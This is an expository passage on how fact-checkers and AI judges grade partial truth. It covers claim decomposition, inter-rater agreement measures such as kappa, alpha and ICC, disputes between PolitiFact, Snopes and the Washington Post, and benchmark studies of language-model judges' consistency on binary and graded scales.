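*Long-form factuality in large language models* (Wei et al., 2024) extended the idea to the open web with a system called SAFE. A language model splits an answer into atomic claims, rewrites each one so that it makes sense alone, drops those irrelevant to the question, and runs Google searches on the rest. The rewriting is necessary because claims often lose their meaning when separated. Schlichtkrull and colleagues give the example of a complaint that Amazon was hurting towns and that "many jobs" were being lost. When the claim about jobs is separated, it has to mention Amazon again.

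Claimify, a more recent tool, focuses on splitting text into claims. When a sentence has several possible readings, it extracts claims only if the context shows which reading is meant (Metropolitansky and Larson, 2025, *Towards Effective Extraction and Evaluation of Factual Claims*).

Adding up the verdicts can recreate the original problem. An invented example is the claim "In March the health department had an accredited laboratory test 40 wells in Eastfield, and the water was safe to drink."

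| Atomic claim | Verdict |
|---|---|
| The tests took place in March. | True |
| The health department ordered them. | True |
| An accredited laboratory carried them out. | True |
| They covered 40 wells in Eastfield. | True |
| The water was safe to drink. | False |

The score is 4 out of 5, or 80%, which sounds like "mostly true". A resident who trusts that score may drink contaminated water. Under Snopes's definition, the same findings would make the claim Mostly False, because its main point is false and only the details are right. The score also depends on how the judge splits the claim. If "40 wells" and "in Eastfield" become separate atomic claims, the score rises to 5 out of 6, or 83%, on the same evidence.

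Weights can help. If water safety counts ten times as much as each other part, the score falls to 4 out of 14, or 29%. But someone has to choose the weights, and the right choice depends on the overseer. An auditor checking whether the department did the work it paid for may care most about the number of wells. Under a stricter rule, one false part would make the whole claim false. The resident would get the right warning here, but the rule would also reject the claim if the water were safe and the laboratory had tested 39 wells. An overseer who sees the five separate verdicts can decide which matter.

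Splitting a claim into parts does little for the other kinds of middle verdict. "Alice has never lost an election" is already a single claim, and its only fault is what it leaves out. Splitting also doesn't work when the error lies in the connection between parts. Nieminen and Sankari imagine a comparison of politicians' and teachers' average salaries in which both figures are correct but not comparable. For causal claims, AVeriTeC's annotators had to judge whether one thing caused the other, regardless of whether each part was true.

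More parts also give the judge more chances to make a mistake. If it is right about each atomic claim 95% of the time and its errors are independent, it will get all five right only about 77% of the time (0.95⁵).

### The dispute over false precision

Some critics think rating scales have a more basic problem than poorly defined grades. Uscinski and Butler (2013), in *The Epistemology of Fact Checking*, argue that fact-checkers treat facts as unambiguous when people can reasonably dispute them. They object to rating several facts as one and to rating predictions. In Nieminen and Sankari's summary of the argument, a checker sometimes has to combine several statements to preserve their context, but the right context is itself politically disputed. A precise-looking grade can therefore depend on a debatable choice about what the claim means.

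The politician Ben Carson wrote in 2014 that "anyone" caught in voter fraud should be deported and lose their citizenship. Snopes took "anyone" to mean illegal immigrants and rated a claim about the remark Mostly True. PolitiFact thought it could mean any American and rated the claim Mostly False, Lee and colleagues report. Averaging the two would give something like "half true", which fits neither reading.

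Jackson's objection is narrower. He accepts that some statements are clearly true or provably false, but says nobody has an agreed method for measuring how false the ones in between are.

In *Revisiting the Epistemology of Fact-Checking*, Amazeen (2015) replied that Uscinski and Butler overgeneralised, drew on organisations that did not check facts regularly or consistently, and gave no figures for some of their criticisms. She also presented a study in which fact-checkers were highly consistent with one another, and argued that they remain useful as long as politicians deceive people unambiguously.

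Amazeen's results support the idea that fact-checkers can agree on whether something is wrong with a claim, but not that they can agree on how wrong it is, so her evidence does not answer the objection to fine grades. Her research on television advertisements treated all grades of inaccuracy as the same. She told Poynter, a journalism institute, that she did this because PolitiFact's scale and the Washington Post's did not correspond (Poynter, 2017). The Post awards one to four "Pinocchios" for increasingly serious falsehoods, and one Pinocchio did not consistently match PolitiFact's Mostly True. By Ballotpedia's account, two Pinocchios may or may not involve a factual error, and a politician who repeats a debunked claim can receive more Pinocchios, so the scale partly measures conduct.

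Agreement doesn't prove accuracy either. Uscinski (2015) pointed out in a further reply, *The Epistemology of Fact Checking (Is Still Naìve)*, that fact-checkers might agree because they share political biases. Similarly, five AI judges built on the same language model may agree because they make the same mistake.

Still, ambiguity is a weak reason to give up grades, since a binary verdict on an ambiguous claim also depends on how one reads the claim. Nieminen and Sankari accept that ratings are partly subjective but consider them legitimate if the checkers justify them with evidence and name their sources. They are more critical of rating predictions and other claims that nobody can check, which they found in 92 of their 858 cases. One was Mitt Romney's claim that Pakistan would soon have more nuclear warheads than Britain. Experts agreed that this could happen, and PolitiFact rated it Mostly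 True. "Mostly true" here meant something like "probable", although the scale is supposed to measure accuracy.

### Reporting truth and confidence separately

A judge can avoid this confusion by reporting degree of truth and confidence as two separate things. Suppose it gives a claim a single score of 50 out of 100. It might be certain that the claim is half right, or it might think that the claim is equally likely to be wholly true (100) or wholly false (0), in which case the average is also 50:

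0.5 × 100 + 0.5 × 0 = 50

An AI judge that calls a claim "half true" may mean that part of the claim is wrong, or that it can't tell whether the claim is wholly true or wholly false. An editor should rewrite the claim in the first case and check it in the second. The judge could show which it means by reporting its confidence separately, as in "half true, 95% confident" or "true, 50% confident."

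The extra figure brings extra work. The designer has to decide whether "95% confident" means that the exact grade is probably right or only that the right grade is close by. The overseer also has more error rates to learn. Six grades and five levels of confidence make 30 combinations. If a team has 600 past verdicts with known answers, spread evenly, it has 100 for each grade but only 20 for each combination. The typical sampling error in an estimated error rate is

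√(p(1 − p) ÷ n)

where p is the true error rate and n is the number of verdicts. For a true rate of 30%, that is about 5 percentage points with 100 verdicts and 10 with 20, which makes it hard to tell a fairly reliable combination from an unreliable one. Using only two levels of confidence would leave 50 verdicts for each combination and bring the error down to about 6 points.

Even then, the editor could not tell from the two figures whether evidence was missing or sources conflicted. The judge would have to add a reason, as in "half true, 60% confident, sources conflict". Each addition takes time to read, which leaves an editor with 200 verdicts and a deadline less time to check claims.

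## How far human fact-checkers agree on degrees of truth

Finer verdicts help only if the judge applies the grades consistently, which human fact-checkers have been trying to do for years. There is no independent measure of how true a claim is, so researchers usually count how often people who grade the same claim choose the same grade. The results matter for AI judges because developers often score them against human labels. If careful people often disagree about a grade, an AI judge that differs from the official one has not necessarily made a mistake.

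### Measuring agreement

Raw agreement, the share of claims on which two checkers give the same verdict, can be high by chance when one verdict is much more common than the others. This happens in fact-checking because journalists mostly pick doubtful claims. Wack and Warren report that only 8% of verdicts across 39 fact-checking organisations were "true". Two checkers who each called a random 8% of claims true and the rest untrue, without reading any of them, would agree about 85% of the time (0.92² + 0.08²).

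Cohen's kappa, written κ, corrects for matches that chance alone would produce:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. Chance agreement depends on how often each checker uses each verdict. If one verdict were much more common than the other, two checkers who agreed on 92% of claims could have a kappa of only about 0.46. The same 92% would give 0.84 if both checkers gave equal numbers of true and untrue verdicts. *ClimateCheck 2026* (2026), a test of automated fact-checking on climate claims, warns that kappa can therefore be misleadingly low for rare labels.

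Researchers often describe kappa values in words. *Decide less, communicate more* (2025), a study of medical fact-checking, cites the usual bands from Landis and Koch (1977), in which 0.21 to 0.40 is fair agreement, 0.41 to 0.60 is moderate, and 0.61 to 0.80 is substantial.

Another weakness of ordinary kappa on graded scales is that it ignores how far apart two verdicts are. It treats "half true" against "mostly false" as the same disagreement as "true" against "false". Weighted kappa gives larger gaps more weight. In its simplest form, a gap of three grades counts three times as much as a gap of one.

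Krippendorff's alpha, written α, also compares observed disagreement with the amount expected by chance. It works with any number of checkers, even if some skipped claims. Researchers can set it to treat all disagreements alike or to weight them by the distance between grades. In the version for ordered grades, when all grades are equally common, a gap of three grades counts nine times as much as a gap of one.

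Suppose two checkers grade 100 claims as true, half true, mostly false or false. Each uses every grade 25 times, and they disagree on 20 claims. The measures of agreement depend on which grades each checker gave those 20 claims.

| | All 20 are "half true" against "mostly false" | All 20 are "true" against "false" |
|---|---|---|
| Raw agreement | 80% | 80% |
| Cohen's kappa | 0.73 | 0.73 |
| Weighted kappa | 0.84 | 0.52 |
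| Krippendorff's alpha (ordered grades) | 0.92 | 0.28 |

Chance agreement is 25%, so kappa is (0.80 − 0.25) ÷ 0.75 = 0.73 in both columns. For weighted kappa, the average gap expected by chance is 1.25 grades. The actual average gap is 0.2 grades in the left column and 0.6 in the right, so weighted kappa is 1 − 0.2 ÷ 1.25 = 0.84 on the left and 1 − 0.6 ÷ 1.25 = 0.52 on the right. A reader who saw only the unweighted kappas could not tell which checkers nearly agree and which flatly contradict each other.

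### The dispute over "completely opposite" ratings

In a 2017 working paper, Chloe Lim, a PhD student at Stanford, compared PolitiFact's ratings with those of the Washington Post's Fact Checker. The abstract, reprinted in *Checking how fact-checkers check?* (2017) on the economics blog Marginal Revolution, reports a Cohen's kappa of 0.52. Lim called this "little agreement" and considered it far below the standard for social science. On Landis and Koch's scale, 0.52 is moderate agreement.

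Lim also reported that 14 of 70 statements had "completely opposite" ratings, and this number got more attention. One headline read "Study Shows Fact-Checkers Are Bad at Their Jobs". Lim had converted both sets of ratings to a scale from 1 (most accurate) to 5 (least accurate), but as Poynter (2017) pointed out, no statement got a 1 from one organisation and a 4 or 5 from the other.

The opposite ratings came from collapsing Lim's five-point scale into two points. Lim grouped PolitiFact's True, Mostly True and Half True with the Post's Geppetto Checkmark (its mark for a true statement), One Pinocchio and Two Pinocchios, and put all other ratings in a second group. If PolitiFact rated a claim Mostly False and the Post gave it Two Pinocchios, the ratings were next to each other on the five-point scale but opposite on the two-point one.

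Poynter counted 15 such conflicts among 71 statements, not 14 among 70. Four had the combination just described, and three more set Half True against Three Pinocchios. No other neighbouring grades lay on opposite sides of the line, so the remaining eight conflicts must have been at least two grades apart. It was therefore wrong to call all 15 "completely opposite", but about half were more than minor disagreements between neighbouring grades.

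Some of the gaps may also have come from the conversion, since the two scales do not match grade for grade. Angie Holan, PolitiFact's editor at the time, told Poynter that Two Pinocchios could correspond to either Half True or Mostly False. *Facts are Harder Than Opinions* (2025), a study of fact-checking by language models, notes that no universal agreement yet exists on how to categorise truthfulness. The amount of disagreement found between two organisations therefore depends partly on which of their grades are treated as equivalent.

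In the published version, *Checking how fact-checkers check*, Lim (2018) found that PolitiFact and the Post agreed fairly well on outright falsehoods and obvious truths, but much less on claims in the range of "Half True" or "Mostly False". According to Lee, Xiong and colleagues (2023), in *Matching claims appendix*, Lim had collected 1,178 fact-checks from PolitiFact and 325 from the Post, with 77 statements checked by both. Arnold (2024), in *Studies Show Professional Fact-Checking Is Subjective*, an opinion article by a conservative critic of fact-checkers, reports that the ratings matched on 49 of the 77, or 64%, with a kappa of 0.47. Those figures imply that about 31% agreement would be expected by chance.

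With 77 statements spread over five grades, the agreement rate for any one grade is very uncertain. Agreement would also be somewhat lower in the middle even if checkers were equally error-prone across the scale, because a middle grade has a neighbour on each side and an end grade has only one. Suppose each checker picks the right grade 80% of the time and otherwise slips one grade up or down with equal probability, staying at the end grade if the slip would take them off the scale. Two such checkers would agree on 82% of claims that belong at an end of the scale, but on only 66% of those in the middle. Lim suggests that politicians also contribute to the drop by sometimes wording their claims ambiguously on purpose.

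### Where the line falls

Results like Lim's can occur whenever someone collapses a graded scale into true and false. The checkers in the left column of the table, for example, differ by one grade on 20 of 100 claims. If the line between true and false falls between "half true" and "mostly false", all 20 differences become contradictions. If the line falls just below "true" or just above "false", the same ratings show no differences and the checkers seem to agree perfectly.

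If the 20 differences were spread along the scale, the result would be less extreme. A line separates two ratings only if it falls between them, so on a four-grade scale, only one of the three possible lines splits a pair of neighbouring ratings. With 20 one-grade differences, each line therefore produces an average of 20 ÷ 3, or about seven, contradictions, but the actual number depends on which line the designer chooses when collapsing the scale. Lim's findings suggest that checkers differ most at the midpoint, which is the obvious choice.

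Collapsing grades into binary verdicts can lower kappa but never raw agreement, since two checkers who chose the same grade will also have the same binary verdict. With the line between "half true" and "mostly false", raw agreement in the example stays at 80%, but chance agreement rises from 25% to 50%, so kappa falls from 0.73 to 0.60. A designer who compared the two kappas might conclude that people are less consistent with binary verdicts, although the binary verdicts come from the same judgements.

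### Two larger comparisons

In *"Fact-checking" fact checkers*, the source of the Ben Carson example, Lee and colleagues compared far more claims than Lim did. They collected 11,639 fact-checks from Snopes and 10,710 from PolitiFact, published between January 2016 and August 2022, and used a program to find claims that both had checked. Of 749 matches, 521 (69.6%) had the same rating. Merging False with Mostly False, and True with Mostly True, raised this only to 74.2%. The researchers then examined by hand the 228 matches whose ratings differed.

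| Reason for the difference | Claims |
|---|---|
| Snopes has extra labels, such as Miscaptioned or Satire | 98 |
| The checkers focused on different aspects | 59 |
| The claims were similar, but differed in a key detail | 57 |
| Snopes had found a claim unproven, and PolitiFact later rated it False | 13 |
| The verdicts contradicted each other | 1 |

Lee and colleagues conclude that the two organisations agree closely, with the Carson claim as the only real conflict. This is good evidence that the two seldom contradict each other, but weaker evidence that they agree on degrees of truth. One of the 59 differences in focus concerned a claim that members of Congress had voted themselves a 21% pay rise. Both organisations found that salaries had not changed since 2009, but Snopes rated the claim False, while PolitiFact rated it Mostly False because a spending bill had increased the budgets for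 members' offices.

The matching program also made errors. Because it paired claims that shared enough words, it could match the claim that five people died during the January 6 Capitol riot with the claim that only one did. When Lee and colleagues tested it on Lim's hand-labelled data, about a quarter of its matches were wrong. Excluding the 57 wrongly matched pairs the researchers found raises the share with identical ratings from 69.6% to about 75%. But they checked only pairs with different ratings, so the 521 apparent agreements may also include wrong matches.

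In *Cross-checking journalistic fact-checkers*, Markowitz, Levine and colleagues (2023) took 513 statements by Donald Trump as president that PolitiFact had rated Half True or lower, and looked for each one in the Washington Post's database of his false and misleading claims. They found 77.4% of them. Two coders independently decided whether each statement was in the database. They agreed on 92.8% of the decisions, but alpha, which corrects for chance agreement, was only 0.797.

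PolitiFact and the Post both graded 109 of the statements, and their grades had a correlation of 0.45, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. They nearly always agreed on claims that PolitiFact rated Pants on Fire, but the spread of Pinocchios for Half True claims seemed random. Most differences were of one grade, and only six were of two. One of the larger differences was over Trump's claim that he had won awards for environmental protection. The Post gave it Four Pinocchios, but PolitiFact rated it Half True because he had once received an award for donating land.

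Correlation is different from agreement. If the Post had always graded one step more harshly than PolitiFact, the correlation could have been perfect without a single matching grade. The database also excluded the most truthful claims, containing only those with two to four Pinocchios, and a narrow range of grades tends to lower a correlation. So the correlation of 0.45 cannot be compared directly with Lim's kappa.

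Markowitz and colleagues also report near-complete agreement on whether statements were false, but their main comparison could hardly have shown disagreement, because every claim in the Post's database was false or misleading and all 513 PolitiFact ratings indicated that something was wrong. A fairer test used the 64 statements that PolitiFact had rated True or Mostly True. Only one of these appeared in the Post's database, although the Post may never have checked some of the others. The researchers also took a random sample of 100 PolitiFact statements. Snopes had checked eight of them and FactCheck.org had checked 21, and the researchers found no disagreement with PolitiFact about whether these were true or false.

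The four researchers checked ten of the statements themselves, choosing between true, false and uncertain. They were unanimous on eight. On the other two, three researchers chose "false", while the fourth believed that the statement was false but found the evidence too ambiguous to say so. The four differed only in how sure they had to be before giving a verdict, so they might all have answered "false" if they had reported their confidence separately.

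### Labels for partial and conflicting evidence

Annotators of an automated fact-checking dataset all use the same set of labels, so their verdicts can be compared without converting between scales. AVeriTeC has four labels, including one for missing evidence and one for conflicting evidence. To measure agreement on them, Schlichtkrull and colleagues had new annotators find evidence and reach a verdict for 100 of the dataset's claims.

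Schlichtkrull and colleagues report two versions of kappa for the same verdicts. Fleiss' kappa, which allows more than two raters, estimates chance agreement from how often annotators used each label, and came to 0.503. Free-marginal kappa assumes that chance would produce all four labels equally often, and came to 0.619. They prefer the free-marginal figure because most of the claims in their data are false. Both figures correspond to a raw agreement of about 71%, yet 0.503 counts as moderate agreement and 0.619 as substantial.

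*TSVer* (2025) uses the same four labels for 304 claims that annotators checked against time series (figures recorded over time). The annotators' free-marginal kappa was 0.77, equivalent to about 83% raw agreement. Annotators may disagree less about numerical evidence than about evidence from the open web, where they can also find different sources.

Agreement was lower for a dataset now called AmbiFC, which Thorne, Glockner and colleagues (2021), in *Evidence-based Verification for Real World Information Needs*, built from questions that people had typed into a search engine. Paid annotators read sections of Wikipedia articles and decided whether each section supported the claim, refuted it or was neutral. Fleiss' kappa was 0.361. The researchers counted 20,366 disagreements between "supported" and "neutral", 10,778 between "refuted" and "neutral", and 6,248 between "supported" and "refuted".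 About five out of six disagreements therefore involved the neutral label, partly because neutral sections were the most common kind.

The annotators in *Evidence Absence Is Not Evidence Insufficiency* (2026) agreed much less when they had to make finer distinctions. Two people labelled 250 examples based on scientific claims and chose the same label, out of five main ones, for 94.4% of them. In the 215 examples that both labelled "not enough information", they agreed on what kind of information was lacking only 54.9% of the time, with a kappa of 0.363. When the researchers merged the kinds into two groups, agreement rose to 93.0% and kappa to 0.714. The people and examples were the same, so the difference comes from granularity alone. Kappa rose here, unlike in the invented example, because most disagreements were between kinds that were merged into the same group.

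### Noise or information

If disagreement in the middle of the scale is mostly noise, such as carelessness, missed evidence or one checker's unusual standards, then averaging or better training should remove it. But some claims may have no single right grade, in which case the disagreement is information about the claim that an overseer would want.

*TRILOGUE* (2026), a dataset of spoken conversations in three languages, had a Fleiss' kappa of 0.714 for its Russian labels but only 0.317 for its English ones. Most of the English disagreement seems to be noise from one of the three annotators, who chose "false" less often than the others, rather than a sign that the claims were more ambiguous. The other two agreed on 91.6% of labels, with a kappa of 0.835. Averaging all three annotators' labels would not remove a consistent leaning like this, but a team that noticed it could retrain the annotator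 or adjust for it.

Averaging helps with random errors. In *Scaling up fact-checking using the wisdom of crowds*, Allen, Arechar and colleagues (2021) had three professional fact-checkers research 207 news articles, while 1,128 members of the public rated only the headlines and openings. The average ratings of small, politically balanced groups of the public matched the professionals' average about as well as the professionals matched one another. According to Arnold, the three professionals were unanimous on just 49.3% of the articles. A lot of random error in individual ratings could explain why the average of untrained people's ratings does so well. However, the result concerns overall patterns across the 207 articles and does not show that an average is meaningful for an article that people can reasonably read in two ways.

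Experts also disagree for reasons they can explain. In *NewsBench* (2026), a test of AI news reporting, experts who verified claims reached an alpha of only 0.39, but they had to record their reasoning with their labels. One claim was that "most states" openly say the structure of the UN Security Council has a serious legitimacy deficit. Experts could reasonably differ over whether the evidence covered enough states to justify "most". An overseer who knew this could change the word to "many".

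Discussion can roughly separate the two kinds of disagreement. If one checker overlooked a document, showing it to them should settle the matter. The two annotators of scientific claims resolved all 14 of their differences over main labels through discussion, although people can also give in to a more confident colleague. In *Decide less, communicate more*, by contrast, five medical experts each assessed the same five claims against research abstracts, and agreement stayed low even after the researchers had improved the task over several rounds of feedback. The paper cautions against generalising from so few claims, but missing evidence cannot explain the disagreement, because all five experts had the same abstracts.

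Sometimes a single person can see that a claim is ambiguous. *We're Afraid Language Models Aren't Modeling Ambiguity* (2023) studied pairs of sentences in which people decide whether the first implies the second, contradicts it or does neither. Agreement was lowest for the middle label, "neutral", with a kappa of 0.44, compared with 0.65 for implication and 0.62 for contradiction. Individual annotators could recognise ambiguous sentences, and this ambiguity explained much of the variation in labels. The claim that the legal drinking age is 18, an example from Thorne and colleagues, is true in the United Kingdom and false in the United States. A checker who notices this can name both readings without needing more votes.

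Both explanations have support, but none of these studies measures how much of the disagreement each accounts for. Random errors could produce a pattern like Lim's, but they do not explain the pay-rise claim, where both organisations had the facts right. For an overseer, a one-grade difference in the middle of a scale is weak evidence that either checker made a mistake. A claim that one checker calls true and another calls false is worth examining more closely, and the comparisons of professional fact-checkers suggest that such cases are rare.

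Dataset creators have mostly treated disagreement as noise. AVeriTeC leaves out persistently disputed claims, and Thorne and colleagues used a program to infer one label from several, then dropped the most uncertain 5% of annotations. This makes the remaining labels more reliable but removes some of the claims that best suit a middle verdict. A judge's score on such a dataset may therefore overstate how well the judge handles ambiguous claims.

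Wu, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Don't Waste a Single Annotation*, kept the disagreement instead. They trained classifiers on "soft labels", which divide the weight between several answers rather than naming one. They based the weights on the annotators' disagreements, stated confidence and second choices. This improved both accuracy and calibration, even though each test item had only one accepted label. The disagreements must therefore have contained some useful information that a majority vote would have discarded.

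## How AI judges behave on binary and graded scales

An AI judge can grade the same answer many times without remembering its earlier grades, so researchers can measure its consistency more easily than a person's. Most researchers have studied how judges rate the quality of AI-written answers rather than the truth of single claims, so their results apply to fact-checking only indirectly.

### Repeated ratings and ties

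Girrbach, Su and colleagues (2025), in *Reference-Free Rating of LLM Responses via Latent Information*, had 12 language models rate answers to 5,000 prompts. Each model rated each answer ten times on a scale from 1 to 5 and ten times on a scale from 1 to 10. Even the most consistent models gave their most common rating only 70–80% of the time, and the least consistent did so 40–50% of the time. Part of this variation comes from temperature, a setting that controls how randomly a model picks its words. Setting it to zero produces nearly the same rating every time, but hides the model's uncertainty without removing it.

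Each prompt came with two answers, one of which OpenAI's GPT-4 had preferred. A judge that agreed with GPT-4 and used its scale well would rate that answer higher.

| Model and scale | Preferred answer higher | Tie | Preferred answer lower |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 70B, 1–5 | 50.1% | 42.5% | 7.4% |
| Llama 3 70B, 1–10 | 61.2% | 27.1% | 11.7% |
| InternLM2.5 20B, 1–5 | 16.9% | 69.0% | 14.1% |
| InternLM2.5 20B, 1–10 | 34.3% | 33.8% | 31.9% |

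With ten grades instead of five, all 12 models produced fewer ties but put more pairs in the wrong order. If an overseer settled every tie by tossing a coin, they would pick the preferred answer 71% of the time using Llama's five-grade ratings and 75% using its ten-grade ratings. With InternLM's ratings, they would pick it 51% of the time on either scale. Across the 12 models, the average gain from the longer scale would be only about 0.6 percentage points, and five models would do slightly worse. Most of the distinctions that the longer scale added were therefore noise, though Llama's were partly real.

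The models also used only part of the scale. Some gave even the rejected answers average scores between 7 and 8 out of 10. Most answers look good when judged alone, so a ten-point scale can work like a three- or four-point one.

Developers can get finer scores without asking for finer grades. A language model assigns a probability to each possible next word, including each number it might give as a rating, and the developer can average the numbers using those probabilities:

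score = 1 × p(1) + 2 × p(2) + … + 10 × p(10)

If a model assigns probabilities of 50% to 7, 30% to 8 and 20% to 9, the score is the weighted average, 7.7. This score doesn't vary from run to run and rarely produces ties. For most of the general-purpose models, it picked the preferred answer as often as ordinary ten-point ratings did, or up to 5 percentage points more often.

Girrbach and colleagues also asked the AI judge whether the answer was good, yes or no, and used the probability of "yes" as the score. This worked about as well for choosing between two answers. But the probabilities were mostly close to 0 or 1, so they matched graded ratings from people and GPT-4 much less well.

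### The intraclass correlation

Researchers who compare numerical scores often use the intraclass correlation, or ICC, instead of kappa. It treats each score as the sum of an overall average, an effect of the item (some answers are better than others), an effect of the rater (some raters are more generous than others) and whatever is left over. The ICC is the share of the variance, a measure of spread, that comes from real differences between items:

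ICC = item variance ÷ (item variance + rater variance + leftover variance)

The ICC is 1 when raters agree exactly on every item and scores vary between items, and about 0 when the scores are unrelated to the items.

Suppose people score three answers 1, 2 and 3, and an AI judge scores them 2, 3 and 4. The ordinary correlation is 1, but the intraclass correlation (ICC) is lower because the judge scores every answer one point higher than people do. The item variance is 1, the rater variance is 0.5 and the residual variance is 0, so the ICC is 1 ÷ 1.5 = 0.67.

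The ICC also depends on how much the items differ. If people score three other answers 0, 2 and 4, and the judge scores them 1, 3 and 5, each of the judge's scores is still one point too high. But the item variance is 4, and the ICC rises to 4 ÷ 4.5 = 0.89. A researcher can therefore get a higher ICC from the same judge by choosing a more varied set of items.

### Scales of 0–5, 0–10 and 0–100

*Grading Scale Impact on LLM-as-a-Judge* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) tested whether the choice of scale affects how well AI judges agree with people. Twelve graduate students and six language models scored the same 150 items on three scales. The items came in equal numbers from six existing tests, which covered sentence similarity, toxic language, moral choices, truthfulness, summaries and open-ended questions. Each student completed the three scales in random order. The researchers compared the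 students' average score for each item with the models' average.

| Scale | Human–AI ICC | Average gap, as a share of the scale |
|---|---|---|
| 0–5 | 0.853 | 11.1% |
| 0–10 | 0.805 | 12.2% |
| 0–100 | 0.840 | 11.5% |

Li and colleagues compared 0–5, 0–10 and 0–100 scales and conclude that 0–5 gives the best agreement overall. But this is weak evidence about granularity, because raters could use fractions, which let them make equally fine distinctions on all three scales. Someone who wanted to give 74 out of 100 could give 3.7 out of 5. Agreement also did not fall steadily as the range grew, since 0–100 did better than 0–10. The researchers did not test a binary scale.

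The differences between scales are also small. The best and worst scales in the table are only 0.048 apart. When Li and colleagues reran two of the models at four temperatures, Gemini 2.5 Flash's agreement with people on the 0–100 scale varied by more than that, from 0.704 to 0.784. The best scale also depended on the task. It was 0–5 for four of the six tests, but 0–10 for the open-ended questions and 0–100 for sentence similarity.

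The kind of item affected human–AI agreement far more than the scale did. On the 0–5 scale, the human–AI ICC was 0.905 for sentence similarity and 0.582 for summaries, although the average gap between people's and models' scores was about 10% of the scale for both. The sentence pairs probably ranged from unrelated to identical, so a gap of that size mattered little. Most of the summaries were probably of similar quality, so the same gap hid most of the differences between them.

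A developer who read only the pooled results would think the models consistent on tasks where they often differ. The six models' scores had an ICC of 0.944 with one another across all 150 items, but only 0.632 for the open-ended questions and 0.573 for the summaries. The people's ICCs on those two tests were higher, at 0.899 and 0.930, partly because the figures average twelve people but only six models.

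Li and colleagues also checked whether each model gave the same item equivalent scores on all three scales. The average ICC was 0.958 for moral choices but 0.740 for open-ended questions, where the smallest model, Mistral 7B, had an ICC of only 0.479. The scales may not have caused some of this inconsistency, because the models ran at a temperature of 1 and would probably have varied on a single scale too.

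### Generous near misses

Some studies compare binary with graded labels. In *When LLM Judges Inflate Scores*, Yu, Li and colleagues (2026) had four small language models judge how relevant passages were to a search query. The models gave either a binary label or a grade from 0 (not relevant) to 3 (perfectly relevant). Human assessors had already graded the passages on the same scale, and the researchers counted human grades of 2 and 3 as relevant for the binary comparison. The table shows the results for one of the two sets of queries.

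| Model | Kappa, binary | Kappa, graded | Graded too high | Graded too low |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B | 0.246 | 0.107 | 61.8% | 8.4% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.304 | 0.163 | 49.7% | 12.2% |
| Mistral 7B | 0.369 | 0.150 | 54.2% | 10.5% |
| Qwen3 8B | 0.421 | 0.215 | 47.0% | 10.3% |

Kappa was lower for graded labels than for binary ones with every model, on both sets of queries. Ordinary kappa counts a near miss as a full disagreement, and a four-grade scale offers more chances for near misses, so the lower values don't mean that the models understood the passages less well when they graded them. Most of the errors were near misses in which the model graded the passage too high. The models often called an irrelevant passage related or highly relevant, but they rarely gave it the top grade.

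An overseer could partly correct for generosity this consistent. It might also be better to ask for grades and convert them to binary labels than to ask for binary labels directly. When Yu and colleagues converted the models' grades using the same cutoff as for the human grades, the models overrated fewer passages than when they gave binary labels themselves. This is probably because "relevant" alone is vague. A model with only two labels may call a loosely related passage "relevant", while a model with four can call it "related", which is then converted to "not relevant".

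The models' confidence was of little use for finding their errors. Yu and colleagues measured confidence as the probability that a model assigned to the label it chose. Gemma's averaged 98.7% when it correctly marked a passage as relevant and 98.9% when it wrongly did so, so an editor would have gained almost nothing by checking its least confident verdicts first.

All four models also tended to give lower grades when the researchers shortened passages without changing their meaning, so the grades didn't depend only on relevance. These models have only 3 to 8 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training), far fewer than leading models have, so larger judges may do better in all these respects.

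### A scoring rule that rewarded hedging

Verma, Saha and colleagues (2026), in *AgentJudgeBench*, tested larger judges on a task with a calculable answer. An AI agent receives a request and plans which software tools to use, with which inputs and in what order. Six AI judges scored such plans on four criteria, giving 0, 0.5 or 1 for each. A conventional program scored the same criteria by comparing the plan with a reference plan, and its scores could fall anywhere between 0 and 1. The judge's match with the program on each criterion was

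match = 1 − |program's score − judge's verdict|

If the program gave 0.67 and the judge 0.5, the match was 0.83.

The researchers then collapsed the three grades into two to see whether the judges would keep their order. They did not.

| Judge | Share of 0.5 verdicts | Match, three grades | Match, collapsed |
|---|---|---|---|
| QwQ-32B | 15.2% | 87.6% | 94.7% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 14.0% | 87.5% | 95.4% |
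| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 18.6% | 85.4% | 94.7% |
| GPT-5.4 | 28.2% | 84.8% | 96.6% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 26.5% | 84.0% | 97.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 12.2% | 81.7% | 90.0% |

GPT-OSS-20B went from fifth place to first, and QwQ-32B lost the lead. The correlation between the two rankings was only 0.03.

The two judges that used the middle grade most gained the most because of how a 0.5 was collapsed. Verma and colleagues changed it to a 0 if the program's score was below 0.5 and to a 1 otherwise. Every 0.5 therefore counted as correct, and a judge that always answered 0.5 would have had a perfect collapsed score.

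Verma and colleagues acknowledge that the rule inflates the scores of judges that hedge, but they still take the new ranking as a sign that the middle grade carries information, and they recommend keeping it. The ranking is weak evidence for that, because an overseer doesn't have the right answers and so could never apply the rule. An overseer converting graded verdicts to binary ones has to treat every 0.5 the same way, as either a pass or a fail. The study does not report how the judges would rank under either fixed rule.

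Of the study's six judges, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-OSS-20B agreed least, giving the same verdict about 70% of the time. But one gave 0 and the other gave 1 in just 0.9% of cases. In 18.2% of cases Claude gave 1 and GPT-OSS-20B gave 0.5, while the reverse happened in 8.3%. Like PolitiFact and the Washington Post, these judges seldom contradicted each other outright but had different standards for partial credit. An overseer who switches from one judge to another can't assume that a 0.5 means the same thing.

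The instructions also affect how judges use the grades. The researchers had told the judges to give a plan 1 unless it had a clear fault. In one test on difficult requests, with no reference plan, the researchers changed the starting score to 0.5. The judges' agreement with the program rose by at most 1 percentage point for plans by the three strongest agents. It rose by 4.1 and 5.6 points for the two weakest agents, whose plans had more faults.

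### Items with more than one defensible rating

A judge that differs from the reference may still be right. In one of Verma and colleagues' examples, a user asks whether a purchase looks abnormal. The agent checks the amount, then the timing, then combines the results, while the reference plan checks the timing first. QwQ-32B gave the agent's plan full marks for order, since neither check depends on the other, but the program gave it 0.33.

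Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues (2025), in *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems in the Absence of Gold Labels*, studied how items with more than one defensible label distort the choice of an AI judge. Developers usually ask people to pick one label for each item, such as toxic or not toxic, and choose the judge that agrees with them most often. When both labels are defensible, the people and the judge still have to pick one, and they may pick differently even if they see the item the same way.

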